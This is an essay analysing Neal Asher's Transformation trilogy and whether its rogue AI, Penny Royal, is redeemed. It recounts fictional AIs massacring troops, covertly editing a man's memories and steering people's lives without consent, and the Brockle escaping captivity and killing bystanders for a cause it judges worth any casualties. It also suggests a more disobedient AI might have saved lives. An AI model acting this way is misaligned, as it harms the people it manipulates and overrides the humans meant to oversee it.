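Thorvald Spear, a bio-espionage officer, dies in the prador war and wakes more than a century later, after someone finds the crystal that holds a recording of his mind. He remembers being trapped on the planet Panarchia, which prador forces had surrounded. A Polity destroyer arrived, and he took it for a rescue ship, but its AI, Penny Royal, turned rogue and slaughtered the troops it should have saved. A reader on Goodreads' *Infinity Engine* page puts the dead at around 8,000. Spear was one of them, and when he learns that Penny Royal is still free, he sets out to destroy it.

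The trilogy gradually corrects Spear's account, in which the ship goes rogue and then commits a massacre. Penny Royal did kill the soldiers, but it was under orders, and the orders drove it insane. It left the Polity only afterwards. Since it was obeying when it committed the crime that made it infamous, a more disobedient AI might have spared everyone on the ground.

In his own summary, Asher describes the orders as ones "no soldier should be forced to obey" but does not say who gave them. One Goodreads reader blames leaders who were safely in the rear. Another reads the trilogy as being about whether it is just to sacrifice soldiers for some objective, which suggests the killing had a military purpose. Since AIs make the Polity's important decisions, an AI probably gave the orders or at least approved them.

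The Polity had also built Penny Royal badly. The AI came from Factory Station Room 101, an enormous war factory that could travel through space, and its crystal mind was faulty, according to Risingshadow's *A review of Neal Asher's Infinity Engine*. The Register's review of *Dark Intelligence*, extracted on Neal Asher's website as *Hardboiled, fast-paced, mind-bending fun*, describes a batch of wartime minds that left the factory in a hurry with "more than a few screws loose". The Polity's factories saved it by outbuilding the prador, but their quality control was evidently poor.

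A faulty mind and a monstrous order might not have been enough to break Penny Royal if it had no emotions. One Goodreads reader sees the trilogy as partly about what might happen if people gave AIs emotions, and another says Penny Royal suffers enormous guilt over the things that broke its mind. After killing 8,000 of its own side, it could not carry on with its duties as an unfeeling AI could have. That is to its credit, but it was a disaster for the people who met it next.

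Spear's memory is also unreliable because Penny Royal edited it. Penny Royal arranged for someone to find his crystal, too. Whatever the edits changed, Spear begins the story hating Penny Royal and determined to kill it, which turns out to be what Penny Royal needs from him.

### Wishes that ruin the person who makes them

After leaving the Polity, Penny Royal sets up in the Graveyard as a kind of evil genie. For payment, it transforms people into their ideal, but in a form so grotesque that it ruins them.

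Isobel Satomi, a Graveyard crime boss, wants to be powerful in an interplanetary crime syndicate. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Dark Intelligence* (2014), Penny Royal grants the wish by starting her slow transformation into a carnivorous centipede. This gives her a sort of power, but she wanted power as a human among humans, and the transformation takes away her humanity. Like Spear, she wants revenge.

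The bargains resemble the trap in Jain technology, but Penny Royal certainly has a mind and understands its clients well enough to fit each punishment to the wish. That makes it more to blame, unless it was too mad to be responsible.

Sverl is a prador who hates the Polity and loathes humans, but he is also extremely curious, which is risky for anyone who deals with Penny Royal. Penny Royal sets off changes that make him steadily more human, especially in his thinking. By *War Factory* he feels responsible for a group of humans and is ready to fight another prador, Cvorn, to protect them. By the last book he is an AI in the body of a golem (the Polity's term for an android), with elements of prador, human and AI minds. One Goodreads reader thinks he ends up much happier and better suited to his life than he was at the start.

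If Penny Royal meant to ruin Sverl, it failed. It may have meant something else, or changed its plans for him later. Readers cannot easily tell, because Asher withholds Penny Royal's thoughts for most of the trilogy.

### The long plan

In *Dark Intelligence*, Spear and Satomi chase Penny Royal separately, and both have reason to wonder whether it is directing their actions. The hunt leads to Masada, home of the Weaver. The Weaver is the only thinking member of the Atheter, a race that gave up its intelligence. There Penny Royal shows Spear evidence of its guilt up close, and he concludes that his role is to execute it.

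*War Factory* is mostly about preventing a war. Cvorn is appalled by Sverl's condition and wants to use it to justify another attack on the Polity, and Penny Royal seems to be trying to stop him. Spear starts to doubt his own motives. According to a reviewer for SFF Chronicles, he realises that Penny Royal probably controls everything he does and is probably the reason he is alive. Penny Royal has also begun to manipulate time, which the prador and the Polity's AIs know is possible but are afraid to try.

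Penny Royal also needs to return to Room 101, where much of *Infinity Engine* takes place. Sverl gains control of the station as everyone else converges on it. Several characters end the story better than they began it. Trent Sobel, a sadistic criminal, becomes a decent man by looking after the shell people and falling in love with three of them. A Goodreads reader insists that Trent redeemed himself and that Penny Royal "just provided the setting". That seems fair, and providing a setting is a more respectful way to help someone than rebuilding their brain.

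The Weaver also does well, getting what it wants from a deal that benefits Penny Royal too. It fares much better than Satomi did. This may show that Penny Royal has changed, although the Weaver comes from an ancient and powerful race and was probably harder to cheat than a gangster.

The action ends at Panarchia, which now orbits a black hole. Spear learns the whole story of the massacre and of Penny Royal's origins through the spine he has. Publishers Weekly's review of *Infinity Engine* (2017) quotes his understanding that he is "the judgment the AI had created for itself". He must either execute Penny Royal or forgive it.

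He evidently does not execute it. The blog SelfAwarePatterns explains that Penny Royal entered a black hole to reach the Omega Point, a supposed final state of the universe, and so pass beyond the universe. A reader on LibraryThing's *Infinity Engine* page says Penny Royal more or less becomes a god, watches the universe end and begin again, and tries to work out how to stop the loop. Letson found the implications "near-metaphysical" and thought for a while that Asher had taken the Polity setting as far as it could go.

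Penny Royal, a mass murderer, goes to Panarchia for judgment but, oddly, leaves with a kind of godhood, which Erebus fought a war to gain but never achieved.

### The Brockle

The Brockle is an AI that wants Penny Royal dead and doesn't care who else dies. Asher introduced it in an earlier story, "The Rhine's World Incident", as an interrogator for the Polity. Its body is a swarm of worm-like units that can combine into human form. By the time of the trilogy it is a prisoner aboard a hulk called the *Tyburn*, named after the old place of execution in London, and it still carries out sentences on the people who come aboard.

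Publishers Weekly notes that the Brockle becomes fascinated with Penny Royal because both have violated ordinary human morality and suffered for it. The Brockle decides that Penny Royal threatens the Polity and that stopping it justifies any number of casualties. It breaks out, killing as it goes, and makes itself steadily more powerful for the confrontation. One Goodreads reader enjoys that the Brockle never considers whether Penny Royal might be doing the same, with a long head start and better tools.

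The Brockle is willing to kill innocent people for the good of the Polity, the same mistake that led to Panarchia and created its enemy, Penny Royal. Nor does it have the excuse of an order. It could claim to have the better cause, since Penny Royal is a mass murderer at large whose abilities frighten nearly every AI in the Polity. But a LibraryThing reader notes that the Brockle is convinced it is destined to take Penny Royal's place, so its motives are probably not all public-spirited.

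Penny Royal has come to regret what it did, while the Brockle has found a reason to do more of the same. The contrast makes Penny Royal look good, which is partly the Brockle's role in the story. Another LibraryThing reader suspected that Asher was using the character to keep the plot going. But being better than the Brockle is a low standard and doesn't settle whether Penny Royal has redeemed itself.

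### Is this redemption?

The case for Penny Royal's redemption depends on three claims, each with some truth in it: that it was not fully responsible for its crimes, that it repaired much of the harm, and that it submitted to the judgment of someone it had wronged.

Diminished responsibility is most convincing as a defence for the massacre at Panarchia. The Polity built a defective mind, put it in charge of a destroyer and gave it an order that broke it. But warship AIs can evidently disobey. The *Trafalgar* deserted after the war, and Penny Royal left after the massacre. If it could leave then, perhaps it could have refused the order. Asher's phrase "forced to obey" suggests that it couldn't, and the breakdown may have freed it to leave.

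The bargains are much harder to excuse. Nobody ordered Penny Royal to turn Satomi into a centipede; it took payment and designed her ruin with some care. This doesn't prove that it was sane, since mad people can plan carefully. But the more completely madness excuses Penny Royal, the less it has to atone for. Its defenders could reply that people often feel bound to make up for harm that wasn't their fault, as a driver who kills a child in an unavoidable accident may want to do something for the family. That comparison fits Panarchia quite well, but not the bargains, in which Penny Royal sold wishes that harmed the buyers.

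Penny Royal's repairs are real. SelfAwarePatterns credits it with correcting many of its wrongs, and the peace between the Polity and the prador survives. However, Cvorn's grievance was what Penny Royal had done to Sverl, so Penny Royal had partly caused the threat of war that it averted. Sverl's happiness is also questionable evidence of atonement, because Penny Royal made the Sverl who is now content. The old Sverl hated humans, never agreed to the change, and would probably have been disgusted by what he became.

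The claim about judgment is the most impressive at first, but Penny Royal's control over the process weakens it. Penny Royal gives one of its victims the evidence against it and lets him decide its fate, which most war criminals don't do. But it also chose him as judge, brought him back from the dead, edited his memories and controlled when he learned the truth. No court would accept a verdict reached that way, even a guilty one, and Satomi had no say in it.

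Penny Royal could reasonably answer that nobody else could have judged it. The Polity had given the order, so it was hardly impartial, and its AIs were mostly afraid of Penny Royal. One Goodreads reader sees the whole trilogy as Penny Royal assembling teams of powerful people to kill it, because it is too powerful for anyone to stop otherwise. If nobody else can punish Penny Royal, it may have to arrange its own punishment. That explains why it had to find a judge and perhaps equip him, but not why it had to tamper with Spear's memory when it could have revived him, told him what happened and asked whether he was willing to judge it.

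The worst objection to Penny Royal's atonement is that it uses people. SFF Chronicles complains that nobody in *War Factory* seems able to do anything of their own free will, and a Goodreads reader says much the same of *Infinity Engine*, where the characters become "pawns, not people". Both are criticizing the storytelling, but their complaint also applies to the atonement. At Panarchia, someone treated soldiers as material for a plan. Penny Royal then uses one of those soldiers, Spear, in a plan to relieve its own guilt. Spear gets a second life, which is a very large benefit, but he never agreed to the terms.

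One LibraryThing reader sees the trilogy as an argument against the idea that the ends justify the means. If so, Penny Royal has only partly learned that lesson. Its remorse seems genuine, and by the end it is no longer hostile in any ordinary sense, but it still arranges other people's lives without asking them. Spear may well have been right to let it go, but he could forgive it only for what it did to him, and it had done a great deal of harm to others.

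### The dark diamond

Penny Royal leaves a fragment of its black crystal to Captain Blite, whose ship and crew it dragged around the Graveyard and beyond during the trilogy. Blite later founds a successful company called Penny Transport, which suggests that he bears no grudge.

In *Dark Diamond* (2025), somebody keeps trying to kill Blite. According to SelfAwarePatterns, whenever he dies, the fragment rewinds time by a few minutes and lets him keep his memory of them, so that he can choose differently. If he dies again, it goes back further, and it repeats this until he survives. When a woman steals the diamond, it apparently forces her to bring it back. It also somehow makes the Polity's AIs incurious, but the disturbances in time eventually draw them and Cormac in.

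This present is generous, but it resembles Penny Royal's old behaviour. It interferes with the thief's will and the AIs' curiosity, and Blite discovers what it does only by being killed. The diamond also attracts unwelcome attention. According to Pan Macmillan, a ruthless AI named Straeger craves its power. One attempt on Blite's life causes mass casualties and leaves much of his body in need of rebuilding. The diamond protects Blite, but bystanders get a second chance only when he needs one.

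Blite and Cormac think they have defeated Straeger, but it returns in *Dark Agent*. On his website, Asher says its mission is to plunge the galaxy into a devastating war. Unlike Penny Royal, Straeger shows no sign of remorse. Its army consists of "p-prador", twisted prador bred from the Spatterjay virus, which makes its hosts immortal and changes them permanently. Asher told SFFWorld that this virus is based on Jain technology and contains the blueprint for Jain soldiers, so Straeger is using a very old weapon. The threat pushes the prador kingdom and the Polity's ruling AI into an uneasy alliance.
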